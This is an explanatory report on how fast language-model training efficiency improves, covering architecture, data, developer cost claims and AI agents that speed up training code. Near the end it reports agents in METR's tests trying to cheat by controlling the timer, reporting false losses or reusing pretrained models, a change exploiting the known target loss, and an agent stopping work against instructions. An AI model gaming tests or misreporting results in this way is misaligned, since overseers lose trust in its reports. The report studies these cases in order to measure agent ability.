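In his newsletter post for Epoch AI, which discusses an earlier version, Ho calls the extrapolation heroic. He notes that the way gains depend on scale might change at larger scales. He also says the experiments were so small because the project had little compute.

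When Gundlach and colleagues widened or narrowed the gap between the two exponents by 25%, keeping the measured loss at 10^16 FLOP unchanged, the total gain ranged from 485 to 35,860. That range includes Ho and colleagues' figure of 22,000, but also a gain 45 times smaller. The two scale-dependent changes provided most of the gain throughout the range, so the estimate of their share is more reliable than the estimate of the total.

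The exponents might be wrong because of how the researchers trained the networks. The Transformer's exponent of 0.093 is close to the 0.092 to 0.106 found in an independent study that split text into tokens the same way. Researchers have studied LSTM scaling much less. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the size of the updates for both networks and found that adding a second LSTM layer made the results worse. But researchers have spent far more time learning to train large Transformers than large LSTMs, so a better training method for LSTMs could narrow the gap.

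Another limitation is that every model trained on passages of 128 tokens, which could favour the LSTM because attention has little chance to use distant words. The Transformer's lead might have been larger with longer passages.

### Mixture-of-experts gains may also grow

A mixture-of-experts model sends each token to only a few of its experts, so it can have many more parameters without doing more arithmetic per token. Gundlach and colleagues did not train any such models. They assumed a gain of about twofold at every scale, based on earlier comparisons with dense models, which use all their parameters for each token.

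Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, estimate a much larger gain. They ran more than 100 experiments and found that many small experts work better than a few large ones. With the best expert size, a mixture-of-experts model trained on 10^20 FLOP should match a dense model trained on 20 times as much compute. Beyond 10^25 FLOP, the factor exceeds 40.

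An earlier study had concluded that mixture-of-experts models lose their advantage at large sizes, but it trained every model on the same 130 billion tokens. Krajewski and colleagues argue that this was too few for the larger models, since their fits suggest that mixture-of-experts models need longer training before the advantage appears. Their runs appear to have used less than 10^20 FLOP each, so the factor of 40 depends on an extrapolation as long as the one for LSTMs.

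Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) provide some direct evidence at a larger scale in *Towards Greater Leverage*. They trained over 300 models at the Chinese company Ant Group and found that the gain grows with computation as a power law. For one design, they predicted a more than sevenfold gain at 10^22 FLOP. To test this, they trained a model with 17.5 billion parameters, of which 0.85 billion are active for each token. It slightly outperformed a dense model with 6.1 billion parameters trained on the same trillion tokens. Training the dense model took about 7 times as much arithmetic, as the ratio of 6.1 to 0.85 suggests.

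This test compares only one pair of models, so it supports the size of the gain but not its growth with computation. *Every FLOP Counts* (2025) provides additional evidence of growth. In its smaller runs, from 10^18 to 3 × 10^20 FLOP, the advantage over dense models increased with computation.

A commenter on a forum copy of *On the Origins of Algorithmic Progress in AI* suggests that older comparisons may have found smaller gains because they gave mixture-of-experts and dense models the same number of tokens per active parameter. In a 2025 study that the commenter cites, activating one eighth of a model saved a factor of 3, and activating one thirty-second saved a factor of 6. The best of these mixture-of-experts models needed 3 and 6 times as many tokens per active parameter as a dense model, respectively.

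The gain may not always grow with scale. *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers* (2026), a theoretical paper, discusses when adding experts mainly changes a scaling law's constants rather than its exponents. In those cases, the saving would be roughly the same at every scale.

If the true factor at 1.3 × 10^22 FLOP is 7 instead of 2, the total rises from 3,360 to about 11,800, which is within a factor of two of Ho and colleagues' figure. However, many of the better expert designs appeared in 2024 or later, so they can't explain much of the progress up to 2023.

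Wall-clock training time may also fall by less than the number of FLOP. When Krajewski and colleagues timed one model on an A100, splitting each expert into 16 gave worse results than splitting it into 8 for the same training time, because routing the tokens took too long.

### Better data instead of better algorithms

The 3,360-fold gain leaves out improvements in training text. Beren Millidge argues in *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress* (2025) that these matter more than most changes to the network or optimizer. He points out that Qwen3, a 2025 model from Alibaba, has almost the same architecture and training setup as Meta's Llama 2 from 2023 but performs far better. He attributes nearly all of the difference to data.

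Millidge writes that Llama 2 was trained mostly on random web pages, whereas Qwen3's data included large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and multiple-choice questions resembling the tests that developers use. He compares Qwen3 to a child whose parents have spent years preparing it for one exam. Llama 2 might well be better at answering questions about obscure forum posts from 2008, but nobody tests for that. He also notes that Scale AI and Surge AI, which sell training data, each had about $1 billion in revenue, mostly from AI developers as far as he could tell.

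Millidge says he is relying on experience in the field and has no detailed evidence. As a direct test, he proposed training a 2022 and a 2025 architecture with the same amount of computation on both 2022 and 2025 data.

*Pretraining progress is mostly data*, a September 2026 post by Dwarkesh Patel and J. Han, describes a very similar experiment. They combined public training recipes from each year from 2019 to 2025 with public datasets from the same years. The recipes run from GPT-2 to OLMo-2. The datasets run from OpenWebText, a copy of GPT-2's training set of web pages linked from Reddit, to the heavily filtered UltraFineWeb. They scored the models on ten fairly easy tests, mostly multiple choice. At 10^19 FLOP, better data reduced the computation needed for a given score by a factor of 12.0, and better recipes by a factor of 3.7.

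Multiplying these factors would give a 44-fold gain. But when Patel and Han changed the recipe and the dataset together, they measured a gain of 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years. As in the Transformer experiments, multiplying separately measured gains overstates the total, and it isn't clear how to divide the 15-fold gain between data and recipes.

The result depends on the tests and the scale of training. The Pile, a 2020 dataset that includes legal opinions, patents and computer code, did worse than OpenWebText, probably because such text helps little with multiple-choice questions in ordinary English. Programming tests might have ranked the datasets differently. Small models may also benefit more from careful data selection because they have less capacity. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, a paper cited by Forethought, found that filtering helps small runs but that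 with enough computation it is best not to filter.

Patel and Han also caution against concluding that research on networks mattered little. Many of its results made larger runs possible, for instance by keeping training stable, and a small experiment does not measure that benefit.

Patel and Han's result is compatible with Gundlach and colleagues' because the two studies cover different changes. Patel and Han tested only Transformer recipes, so their comparison began after the largest gain in Gundlach and colleagues' account. They also measured test scores, while Gundlach and colleagues measured the loss on ordinary web text. In a comment under a forum copy of *Most Algorithmic Progress is Data Progress*, one of Gundlach's coauthors stresses that their gains apply only to loss, and that they do not claim better data must explain the unexplained part of Ho and colleagues' gain.

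Scale-dependent methods can't explain every recent improvement in test scores either. In his post for Epoch AI, Ho observes that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training computation, and he thinks better data is the more likely reason. Post-training may also have contributed, but none of these experiments include it. Forethought suspects that reinforcement learning works better in larger models, but nobody has published measurements of its gain at different scales.

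### How much is left after the Transformer

Byrnes tries to count only improvements to the learning algorithm itself. In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, he sets aside the Transformer and the Chinchilla correction and estimates that everything else since 2018 has reduced training computation by less than a factor of 10:

| Improvement | Factor |
|---|---|
| Mixture-of-experts models | 2, perhaps 3 |
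| Four refinements to the Transformer and its training, plus better tokenization | under 1.5 |
| Other changes, including those since 2023 | 2 |

With the higher figure for mixture-of-experts models, the factors multiply to about 9. A tenfold gain since 2018 would average about 30% a year. Byrnes counts data and faster code separately. He also leaves out methods that let models process much longer passages, which he considers very important but cannot express as a factor.

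Most of the figures in Byrnes's tally come from Gundlach and colleagues' paper, so it isn't independent support for their findings. The last factor of 2 is a guess. Byrnes says he is far from an expert, and he first estimated 3 to 5, then raised it to 10 after readers objected. If mixture-of-experts models save a factor of 7 in large runs, the same multiplication gives about 21.

The NanoGPT speedrun also suggests that his total is too low, at least for small models. Contestants started from what was already a Transformer and cut the computation needed to train the smallest GPT-2 about 28-fold, without changing the source of the training text. Some of their methods may not help large models. But training the 350-million-parameter model also became 14 times faster, so the total could be below 10 only if much of that gain disappeared in larger models.

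## Developers' claims of cheap training: DeepSeek-V3 and Magic

The contests and most of the experiments used models far smaller than the ones companies sell. Some companies publish efficiency figures for their large models, but outsiders cannot check all of the calculation. In December 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a model close to the best American ones for $5.6 million. In September 2026 Magic, which develops AI for programming, claimed to have matched a newer DeepSeek model for about $0.5 million.

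### DeepSeek-V3's $5.6 million

In the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), DeepSeek reports that training took 2.788 million chip-hours on H800s, a version of the H100 with slower links between chips. At an assumed rental price of $2 per chip-hour, that would cost $5.576 million. Pretraining on 14.8 trillion tokens took 2.664 million of those hours, or 54 days on 2,048 chips. Preparing the model for longer passages took another 119,000 hours, and post-training took 5,000.

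These figures are consistent with one another. With 37 billion active parameters, pretraining takes 6 × 37 billion × 14.8 trillion, or 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Each chip must then have delivered about 343 trillion FLOP/s, which is 35% of the H100's dense 16-bit peak and within the usual range. *LLM Architecture, Scaling Laws, and Economics* (2025) uses general scaling formulas and gets a similar total of 2.5 million chip-hours. That agreement may be partly luck, because the paper's calculation applies a rule for dense models to all 671 billion of V3's parameters.

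Neither calculation proves that DeepSeek trained on 14.8 trillion tokens. In *On DeepSeek and Export Controls*, Amodei accepts the claimed cost but notes that outsiders can verify a model's size, not how much text it was trained on.

The $5.6 million covers one successful training run. DeepSeek excludes from it the cost of earlier research and of test runs of designs and data. DeepSeek also used a model from its R1 series to teach V3 to reason, and the total presumably leaves out that model's training. Amodei cites reports that DeepSeek owned about 50,000 chips of the H100's generation, worth around $1 billion. The V3 run used 4% as many chips.

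*Rethinking LLM Advancement* (2025) compares V3 with Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, which needed 30.84 million H100-hours, 11 times as many as V3, and performed comparably or worse. Llama is a dense model, so it does 10.9 times as much arithmetic per token (it uses 405 billion parameters for each token, and V3 uses 37 billion). If the two runs used similar amounts of text, V3's mixture-of-experts design explains nearly all of the saving. V3's 8-bit arithmetic and careful scheduling of data transfers probably served mainly to keep utilization normal on chips with slow links.

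A mixture-of-experts model trains quickly only if its experts get similar amounts of work. For each token, the network scores all the experts and picks the highest-scoring ones. If a few experts attract most of the tokens, the chips that hold the others sit idle. Developers usually add a penalty for uneven loads to the loss, but a large penalty makes the model worse. DeepSeek instead relied mainly on adding an adjustable number to each expert's score. After every training step, the program lowers this number for overloaded experts and raises it for underloaded ones. The number affects which experts receive a token but not how much weight their outputs get.

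### What Magic measured

Magic's *&gt;10x More Efficient Pretraining* (2026) compares the company's unreleased model with four open ones: DeepSeek V4 Pro and the smaller V4 Flash, Moonshot AI's Kimi K2, and NVIDIA's Nemotron 3 Ultra. All are base models, meaning they have had no post-training. Base models' answers depend heavily on how a question is worded, so Magic measured how well the models predict text instead of how well they answer questions.

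Loss per token would be misleading here because each developer cuts text into tokens differently, and a model with longer tokens makes fewer but harder predictions. Magic used bits per byte, which *Parameter Golf* defines as

bits per byte = −(sum of log₂ of the probability of each correct token) / (number of bytes in the text)

A token adds 1 bit to the total if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and 6.6 bits if the model gave it 0.01. DeepSeek V4 Pro scores 0.202 bits per byte on Magic's code test. That is about 0.8 bits for a four-byte token, equivalent to giving the correct token a probability of 0.57.

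The code came from Magic's own programs and private code acquired from other startups. The papers were recent and rarely cited. For mathematics, Magic had Kimi K3, Moonshot's newer model, write step-by-step solutions to private problems and kept the solutions with correct answers. Magic removed any test document that shared a run of 96 characters with its training data. It could not do the same for the other models' training data, but any overlap there would make Magic's advantage look smaller.

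| Model | Pretraining (FLOP) | Code | Papers | Mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magic, small run | 1.12 × 10^22 | 0.222 | 0.463 | 0.770 |
| Magic, medium run | 1.58 × 10^23 | 0.202 | 0.407 | 0.647 |
| Magic, large run | 1.63 × 10^24 | 0.194 | 0.383 | 0.587 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 9.67 × 10^24 | 0.202 | 0.404 | 0.678 |

The medium run, which cost about $0.5 million, matches V4 Pro on code, falls slightly short on papers and beats it on mathematics, with 61 times less computation. To get an exact multiplier for each test, Magic fitted a scaling law to its own runs and used it to calculate how much computation its method would need to match V4 Pro's loss. For code, this is about 2 × 10^23 FLOP, compared with V4 Pro's 9.67 × 10^24, which gives a multiplier of 48. The comparison doesn't require extrapolation, since V4 Pro's losses all lie within the range of Magic's runs.

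Estimating the multiplier requires very accurate losses. Between the medium and large runs, ten times as much computation lowered the loss on code by only 4%, so a 1% error in V4 Pro's loss would change the multiplier by a factor of roughly 1.3 to 1.8. Such an error is a real risk, because Magic found faults in some of the public software for running the open models. Magic had the company Fireworks check the results with separate software.

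Magic counts FLOP as 6 × active parameters × tokens for every model. This leaves out attention, which Magic says is a minority of the total, and any computation used to write or select training text.

### From 12 to 127 times

The multiplier depends heavily on the test and on the model that Magic compares itself with:

| Test | V4 Flash | V4 Pro | Kimi K2 | Nemotron 3 Ultra |
|---|---|---|---|---|
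| Private code | 29 | 48 | 31 | 47 |
| Research papers | 24 | 45 | 41 | 35 |
| Mathematical reasoning | 72 | 127 | 58 | 15 |
| Computer science papers | 62 | 120 | 108 | 69 |
| Engineering papers | 26 | 48 | 49 | 38 |
| Physics papers | 16 | 29 | 29 | 24 |
| Mathematics papers | 12 | 21 | 16 | 22 |

On mathematical reasoning, Nemotron had a lower loss than V4 Pro with about two thirds of the computation. Much of the factor of 127 therefore reflects V4 Pro's poor result on this test. Magic's advantage over the most efficient open model in each row ranges from a factor of 12 to a factor of 62.

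The multiplier over V4 Pro is 120 for computer science papers and 21 for mathematics papers. A better network or optimizer should help with all subjects about equally, so the choice of training text probably explains a good part of the larger figure. Magic says it deliberately gives less weight to subjects such as local news, sports and facts about notable people. A developer who wants a general chatbot would have to use some of the saved computation to train on those subjects.

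DeepSeek trained V4 Pro with a fairly small active network on a great deal of text, but this explains little of the model's apparent inefficiency. Such a model takes less computation to run but more to train. By Hoffmann's scaling law for dense models, the best balance of size and text would have reached V4 Pro's loss with only about a fifth less training computation. For V4 Flash, the same formula gives a saving of about half.

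The price of $0.5 million is believable if the FLOP count is right. It is about $3.20 per 10^18 FLOP, twice what DeepSeek-V3's pretraining cost by the same count. But like DeepSeek's figure, it excludes the cost of finding the method. Magic lists three earlier large runs, which together used 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP, 41 times as much as the medium run. Including the current runs, Magic's total is 86% of the computation in V4 Pro's final pretraining. DeepSeek must have had earlier runs too, so these runs don't cancel Magic's advantage, but they mean that nobody could have produced Magic's model from scratch for $0.5 million.

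Magic credits the gain to tens of changes to the network, optimizer, training objective and data. It used NanoGPT speedruns to test ideas quickly, but found that many changes that improved tiny models did not help large ones.

### What would confirm the claim

No one outside Magic seems to have published a test of its model. Anyone can download DeepSeek's V4 base models and repeat the tests of them, though not on Magic's private test sets. Fireworks checked only the open models.

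Magic has published neither its model's parameter count nor the number of training tokens. If it released the weights, researchers could count the active parameters and measure the loss on text of their own choosing. They would still have to rely on Magic for the number of tokens, as they rely on DeepSeek for DeepSeek-V3's. An auditor with access to the training logs could check that number. A stronger test would be for another developer to train a model by the same method and get the same loss.

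Practical tasks matter as well, because good predictions of text don't guarantee a useful model. By Magic's measurements, Nemotron predicts text better than V4 Pro, yet it does worse on benchmarks after reinforcement learning. Magic suspects that Nemotron's post-training was weaker. After a short course of reinforcement learning, Magic's own large model answered over 90% of the questions on AIME 2026, a mathematics contest for American high school students. That is encouraging, but Magic ran the test itself, on the $4 million model, and the test didn't measure programming ability.

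DeepSeek itself places V4 Pro about three to six months behind the leading models, according to The Decoder's *As agentic AI pushes rivals to raise prices and cap usage*. The $0.5 million model would therefore not match the best models even if the claims about it were fully confirmed.

### Muse Spark and Kimi K3

Larger companies claim smaller gains. Meta says in *Introducing Muse Spark* (2026) that its new pretraining method matches the capabilities of its previous model, Llama 4 Maverick, with less than a tenth of the computation. Meta spent nine months changing the network, optimization and data, then fitted a scaling law to a series of small models. The claim therefore assumes the gain holds at full size.

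*Life After Llama* notes that Meta did not disclose the model's size, design or training data. *Reflection's Beam aims to undercut Chinese open models with fewer tokens* (Marshall, 2026) reports that in October 2026 Meta released a related model, Muse Spark Open, with 816 billion parameters. Outsiders can now test that model, but they can't tell from its weights how much computation was used to train it.

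Moonshot reports a gain of about 2.5 times for Kimi K3 over Kimi K2. *Kimi K3 reveals how a giant frontier AI model works* explains this figure as improvement in the model for a given amount of computation. Moonshot's technical report, *Kimi K3* (2026), attributes the gain to new ways of passing information through the network, a design that uses only 16 of 896 experts for each token, and better training methods and data. The two models came out about a year apart, so the rate is close to the 2.8 times a year that Ho and colleagues found for earlier language models.

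Meta's gain also depends on the baseline. Magic reads Meta's results as a gain of 3.3 times over Kimi K2, much less than the tenfold gain over Maverick. Magic reports that its own method has an advantage over Kimi K2 of 31 times on code and 58 times on mathematical reasoning. These figures would make Magic's method roughly 9 to 23 times as efficient as the new methods of Meta and Moonshot, both of which have far more computation for experiments. The ratio is rough because the three companies used different tests, but a gap that large needs better evidence than a company's own charts.

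### Amodei's factor of 4

In the DeepSeek essay, Amodei also guesses that efficiency improves about 4-fold a year. He starts from a 2020 estimate of 1.68-fold a year by his former team at OpenAI. That is the yearly equivalent of Hernandez and Brown's 16-month halving time, so it apparently comes from image recognition. He says the pace has probably risen a lot since then, and that the old figure leaves out hardware and more efficient use of it.

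It isn't clear whether Amodei's factor of 4 a year includes cheaper hardware. If it does, and a dollar buys 30% more computation each year, as Epoch AI estimates, then software accounts for a factor of about 3.1 a year, which is very close to Ho and colleagues' estimate.

Amodei uses the trend to argue that DeepSeek-V3 was nothing unusual. Anthropic trained Claude 3.5 Sonnet 9 to 12 months earlier for a few tens of millions of dollars. On his trend, an equally good model should cost 3 to 4 times less after that long. He also judges V3 to be worse than Sonnet, by about as much as if it had been trained with half the computation, so a cost 8 times lower would be normal. Eight times V3's $5.6 million is about $45 million, which fits his description of Sonnet's cost. However, the factor of 2 is his own judgement of a competitor's model, and he has not published Sonnet's exact cost.

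If training efficiency improves 4 times a year, a 50-fold gain would take almost three years. Magic claimed a 50-fold gain over DeepSeek V4 Pro less than a year after that model came out.

In *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)*, Byrnes suspects that Amodei counts some hardware gains twice. One case is software that only restores utilization after a company adds chips. Another is a new chip that can do arithmetic with fewer bits. If adapting the training method to this chip makes training 1.3 times cheaper, someone who credits that gain to both better methods and the chip's higher peak speed gets 1.3 × 1.3, or about 1.7, instead of the real gain of 1.3.

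Byrnes is suspicious mainly because a fourfold gain each year compounds to about 16,000-fold over the seven years Amodei had worked on Transformers, and he can't find improvements that add up to anything like that. But Amodei gave fourfold as the current rate and said the rate had risen. If it was 1.68-fold a year until 2020 and then climbed steadily to fourfold in 2025, the total over seven years would be only about 330-fold. Byrnes considers this reading too generous and thinks Amodei must mean at least 3,000-fold, though he admits he is still confused about what Amodei meant.

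In the comment thread *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a reader challenged Byrnes with a plot in which Gopher, a DeepMind model, scored higher on HellaSwag than two other models. Byrnes replied that better text could explain the difference, since Gopher's training text contained about 20 times as much material from books. If Amodei's figure of 4 includes gains from better text, which Byrnes leaves out of his tally, part of their disagreement is only about what to count.

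## AI systems that speed up the training of AI systems

People found most of the training methods described so far. AI systems now look for such methods too, which is the second meaning of "self-refining". Published speedups range from none to about 52-fold. Much of this variation arises because some AI systems started with slow code, while others started with code that people had already spent almost two years making faster.

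### AlphaEvolve and Gemini's training time

Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve improves programs by trial and selection. The user supplies a starting program and an automatic test that scores it. Two Gemini language models then propose changes to the code. One is fast and produces many ideas, while the other is slower and produces better ones. The system runs each new version, scores it, and stores it in a database. An evolutionary rule picks which stored programs to give the models in the next round, so successful versions become the basis for further changes.

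Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2025) reports that the AI system of the same name improved a matrix multiplication program used to train Gemini. A chip's fastest memory holds only a small part of a large matrix, so the program has to split the multiplication into blocks, and the choice of blocks affects how much data the chip must move. AlphaEvolve found a better way to split it, which made the multiplication 23% faster and cut Gemini's training time by 1%.

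The overall saving is small because this multiplication took up only a small part of the run. Running it 1.23 times as fast saves 1 − 1/1.23, or 19%, of the time spent on it. Since that saved 1% overall, the multiplication must have taken about 5% of the training time, and no speedup of it could have saved more than that.

Cutting 1% from a three-month training run saves just under a day. Ho and colleagues found that the computation language models need for a fixed result falls 2.8-fold a year, which is about 1% every three and a half days. The saving in engineers' work may matter more. Google DeepMind reports that tuning such a program used to take experts weeks and now takes days of automated experiments.

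Novikov, Vũ and colleagues (2025) note in *AlphaEvolve* that the system runs on the same model whose training it sped up. This creates a feedback loop, but a 1% saving in training time is too small to make the next model noticeably better at finding improvements.

Google DeepMind's *AlphaEvolve* (2026), an update from a year later, gives no new figure for Gemini but reports much larger gains for customers. The payments company Klarna doubled the training speed of one of its largest Transformers, and the software company Schrödinger sped up the training and use of its models of forces between atoms about fourfold. Google has many engineers working on Gemini's training code, so the customers' programs probably had more room for improvement. The update also says Google regularly uses AlphaEvolve to design its chips, but that changes the hardware instead of making better use of it.

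### Reproducing known records

The NanoGPT speedrun offers a way to compare AI systems with people, because its history shows exactly what each contestant changed and how much time it saved. Zhao, Magka and colleagues (2025), in *The Automated LLM Speedrunning Benchmark*, turned 19 of the early records into tasks. They gave an AI agent (a language model that can write code, run it and act on the results) the program behind one record and had it try to match the next. They scored it by the share of the human speedup that it recovered:

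share recovered = (old record − agent's time) / (old record − new record)

The first record with Muon, for example, cut the time from 31.4 minutes to 24.9. An agent that got from 31.4 minutes to 28 would score 3.4/6.5, or 52%.

Zhao and colleagues tested o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Without hints, no agent recovered more than 20% of the human speedup on average. When given pseudocode (an outline of the program in near-English) describing the next record's changes, o3-mini recovered about 40%. Adding a prose description and a short paper raised its best result to 46%, the highest of any agent.

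Many of the agents' programs crashed. DeepSeek-R1 generally did worse with a single hint than with none, probably because it attempted complicated changes and broke the code. When Zhao and colleagues gave o3-mini documentation for the new PyTorch feature behind the record that introduced attention windows, its score on that record fell from 10% to 6%.

In another test, o3-mini had every hint available but built on its own code instead of starting each task from the human record. It recovered about 60% of the first speedup, 20% of the second and none of the third. An agent working alone for a long time faces this harder version of the problem.

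These results are out of date, but newer models are hard to test in the same way because their training data includes descriptions of the records. When METR started Claude Opus 4.7 from the five-minute record of November 2024, the model wrote that it would apply known speedrun improvements, beginning with value embeddings, the idea behind the second record after that one. A good score from that starting point might therefore reflect memory more than an ability to discover methods.

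### Autoresearch on nanochat

In March 2026 Karpathy let an agent work on nanochat, his program for training a model to beat GPT-2. He called the system autoresearch. The agent changes the training code and trains a small model for up to five minutes. If the loss falls, it keeps the change. Otherwise it goes back to the previous version.

The agent ran about 700 experiments in two days and kept about 20 changes. Fortune (2026) reports that the same changes made training a larger model 11% faster. According to gu-log's *Agents Can Tune Neural Nets Now?* (2026), the agent had worked on a network of depth 12, and the changes cut the time for a network of depth 24 to match GPT-2 from 2.02 hours to 1.80.

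The test on the larger model matters because some of the 20 changes may have seemed to help only by chance in such short runs, or may have helped only the small network. Together, the changes still saved substantial time at twice the depth. The agent also tested each change on top of those it had already kept, so the gains overlapped less than in Gundlach and colleagues' experiments with Transformer components.

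RepoPilot also attributes the next leaderboard entry, at 1.65 hours, to autoresearch. Together, the two entries made training 1.22 times faster. In the previous five weeks, changes made without autoresearch had made it 1.5 times faster, mostly by switching to a better dataset. The program was only a few months old, and far fewer people had worked on it than on the speedrun, though Karpathy had thought it was already fairly well tuned.

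### Two weeks on the optimizer track

Prime Intellect, a company that rents out computing power and trains models, ran a much larger test, described in *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026). Two agents, OpenAI's Codex running GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Code running Opus 4.7, spent two weeks on the speedrun's third track. They did about 10,000 training runs and used about 14,000 hours on H200s, a version of the H100 with more memory.

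On this track, the network and the text are fixed, and contestants may change only the optimizer and related settings, such as the size of the updates and the network's starting values. The winner is the program that reaches the target loss in the fewest training steps, however long each step takes, so a record may not reduce training time.

The agents worked in several sessions. The table gives the fewest steps that each needed:

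| Session | Claude Code | Codex |
|---|---|---|
| First, working separately | 3,100 | 3,296 |
| First, after exchanging notes | – | 3,205 |
| Second | 3,040 | 3,037 |
| Third | 2,930 | 2,950 |

The best human result was 2,990 steps, so Claude Code beat it by 2%.

Much of this progress depended on people. In the first session, Claude Code adopted Contra-Muon, a variant of Muon that a contestant had posted publicly. Claude Code found the method only because it had stopped working and Prime Intellect had to restart it, after which it checked the latest submissions. Neither agent reliably checked for new submissions during a run. Human contestants overtook the agents after the second session, and the agents then built on the newer human methods.

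In a separate session, Prime Intellect required every idea to be new instead of a recombination of published methods. Neither agent improved on the baseline. Both were good at testing many settings and combining existing methods, but not at inventing new methods that worked.

The agents also made mistakes that an experienced researcher might avoid. When they tried a new optimizer, they sometimes adjusted the settings specific to it without first finding a suitable update size, so they may have rejected good methods too early. They kept adding components and rarely tested whether the old ones still helped. When Prime Intellect had Claude Code remove components one at a time and readjust the settings, Claude Code saved about 20 steps, a third of its final lead over the human record.

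Prime Intellect's staff intervened in the agents' work about 100 times, mostly to check on progress but sometimes because an agent had broken the rules or fixated on one method. In the first session, Claude Code was idle for about 22 hours after deciding that it had finished, despite instructions to continue. Codex rarely stopped but sometimes spent hours testing minor variations of the same settings. Prime Intellect describes the experiments as informal and the result as a lower bound on what such agents can do.

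### Speedrun records that credit an AI system

On the main track, which measures time, METR counted four records up to April 2026 that name an AI system beside a human contributor:

| Record | System | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| 32 | Hiverge | Faster work across the eight chips, adjustable layer connections |
| 60 | Locus | Several steps of the loss calculation combined in one program |
| 69 | Aster | Better memory access |
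| 72 | Station | Larger updates late in training, shorter passages at the start |

Station also found that the compiled code had been silently ignoring a setting for the attention window. People had missed this error for months.

All four systems came from teams that build AI specifically for research. The records don't show how much people guided the systems, how many attempts failed or how much computation the systems used. METR did not rate any of the four ideas as deep, but four recent human records picked at random would probably look similar.

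A later record, Recursive's 77.34-second run of June 2026, also came from an AI system and was 3% faster than the previous record. Wang describes it as a case of AI improving AI.

### The price of a 1% gain

A record set by an AI system shows that the system can find an improvement, but not whether it did so more cheaply than a person would have. In July 2026 METR proposed measuring this with the expenditure horizon, the budget at which a person and an agent, each given that amount, would achieve the same improvement.

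Suppose human work costs $2,500 for every 1% of speedup, and an agent finds a 1% speedup for $500 and then nothing more. With a budget of $500, the agent achieves more, because human work would yield only a 0.2% speedup. The two are equal at $2,500, which is therefore the agent's expenditure horizon, and human work achieves more with any larger budget.

To estimate the cost of human labor, METR interviewed two leading contestants about six of their records. These had taken 142 hours and cut the training time by 9.8%, or about 14 hours for each 1%. METR also had a language model estimate the hours spent on each record from its code and discussion. After raising those estimates to match the interviews, METR arrived at 16 hours for each 1%. At $150 an hour, that is $2,400, which METR rounds to $2,500.

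Contestants spent most of their time on ideas that failed. One of them also reported about 500 hours of general thinking and discussion over 18 records, or about 28 hours per record. Contestants reported an average of 24 hours per record for the six records, so including this extra time would roughly double the estimate for his work. The estimate also excludes the work of researchers whose papers the contestants used.

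METR then ran six models as agents, starting from record 78, which took 85.56 seconds. Each could spend up to $10,000 over five days and use 32 H100s for its experiments. GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 had horizons of zero, and the other four had horizons of $600 to $3,300.

The best were Opus 4.8, with a speedup of about 1.5%, and GPT-5.5, with about 1%. Their horizons depend heavily on the assumed human cost:

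| Human cost of a 1% speedup | Horizon of Opus 4.8 | Horizon of GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| $1,000 | $120 | $160 |
| $2,500 | $3,300 | $2,300 |
| $10,000 | $14,400 | $9,400 |

Even at the highest of these costs, the horizons would be short compared with the roughly $250,000 of human work that METR estimates went into the whole contest. Experiments made up 70 to 90% of most agents' spending, and METR thinks a better setup would waste less on them. But lower costs would not change the horizons much, because the agents seemed to be running out of improvements they could find.

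The agents look better when progress is measured in calendar time. Between January 2025 and April 2026, the contestants, mostly humans but including a few AI systems, cut the training time by 57%, or about 1% every five days. Opus 4.8 found its 1.5% improvement in a run of at most five days. However, METR suggests that the agents' progress slows because they can find only certain kinds of improvement. If that is right, a second run would mostly find the same improvements again.

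Prime Intellect's test also looks expensive by this measure. Its 14,000 chip-hours would cost $42,000 at $3 each, whereas a 2% gain on the main track takes about $5,000 worth of human work. The comparison is rough because the two tracks differ, the agents had to find many earlier improvements before they reached the record, and Prime Intellect used chips that would otherwise have been idle.

### Why GPT-5's gains disappeared

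GPT-5 appeared to make progress during its run, but when METR retested the final program, it was no faster than the code GPT-5 had started from.

Times and losses vary a little from run to run, so an agent that tries many useless changes and keeps the one with the best result will usually keep one that got lucky. If measured times vary randomly with a standard deviation of 0.2%, the best of 100 changes that do nothing will appear, on average, about 0.5% faster than the original. If the agent makes that result its new record and continues, it can go on to accept more changes because of lucky measurements.

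METR let agents measure a program as often as they liked and told them to confirm promising changes with eight runs. This reduces the noise, but if agents try enough changes, some ineffective ones will still pass by chance. METR therefore ran every program reported as an improvement at least 40 more times. Luck in the earlier runs does not carry over to new ones, so only real gains remain. The newer models' gains also shrank on re-testing but did not disappear.

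Some of the real gains were of little use. The speedrun's maintainer judged that he could accept about 70% of the ideas from Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5. The acceptable ideas provided 60% of Opus 4.8's speedup and 50% of GPT-5.5's. He rejected a change by GPT-5.5 that stopped updating part of the network once the loss was within about 0.001 of the target. That change saves time in the contest only because the exact target loss is known in advance.

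He liked GPT-5.5's faster way of loading training text, which it found by studying how long each step took. Most of Opus 4.8's gain came from giving a larger share of the steps to the last stage of training, which uses longer passages. This let the model being trained reach the target about 60 steps sooner. But he described most of the changes as "fiddling with knobs" and thought they would be less useful for other models.

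In early versions of METR's test, agents tried to cheat by controlling the timer, reporting a false loss or starting with a model they had already trained, so METR moved the timing and loss calculation into files the agents could not edit.

### How a 52-fold gain and a 2% gain can both be true

Anthropic reports far larger gains on its own test, in which a model has to speed up a program that trains a language model. It says the speedup rose from about 3 times in May 2025 to about 52 times in April 2026. Anthropic develops the models it tested, and no outside group appears to have repeated the test.

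The agents in Anthropic's test start with unoptimized code, which may process examples one at a time, move data unnecessarily, or use more precise arithmetic than training needs. The fixes are well known, and some make a program several times faster. By contrast, the speedrun's contestants had applied the obvious fixes long before METR's agents started working on it.

By METR's cost estimates, the first $50,000 or so of human work on the speedrun made training about 15 times faster, at roughly $200 for each 1% speedup. The next $200,000 made it only about 2.3 times faster, at $2,500 for each 1%. Even the same person would therefore get very different results on a test that starts from Karpathy's 45-minute program and one that starts from record 78.

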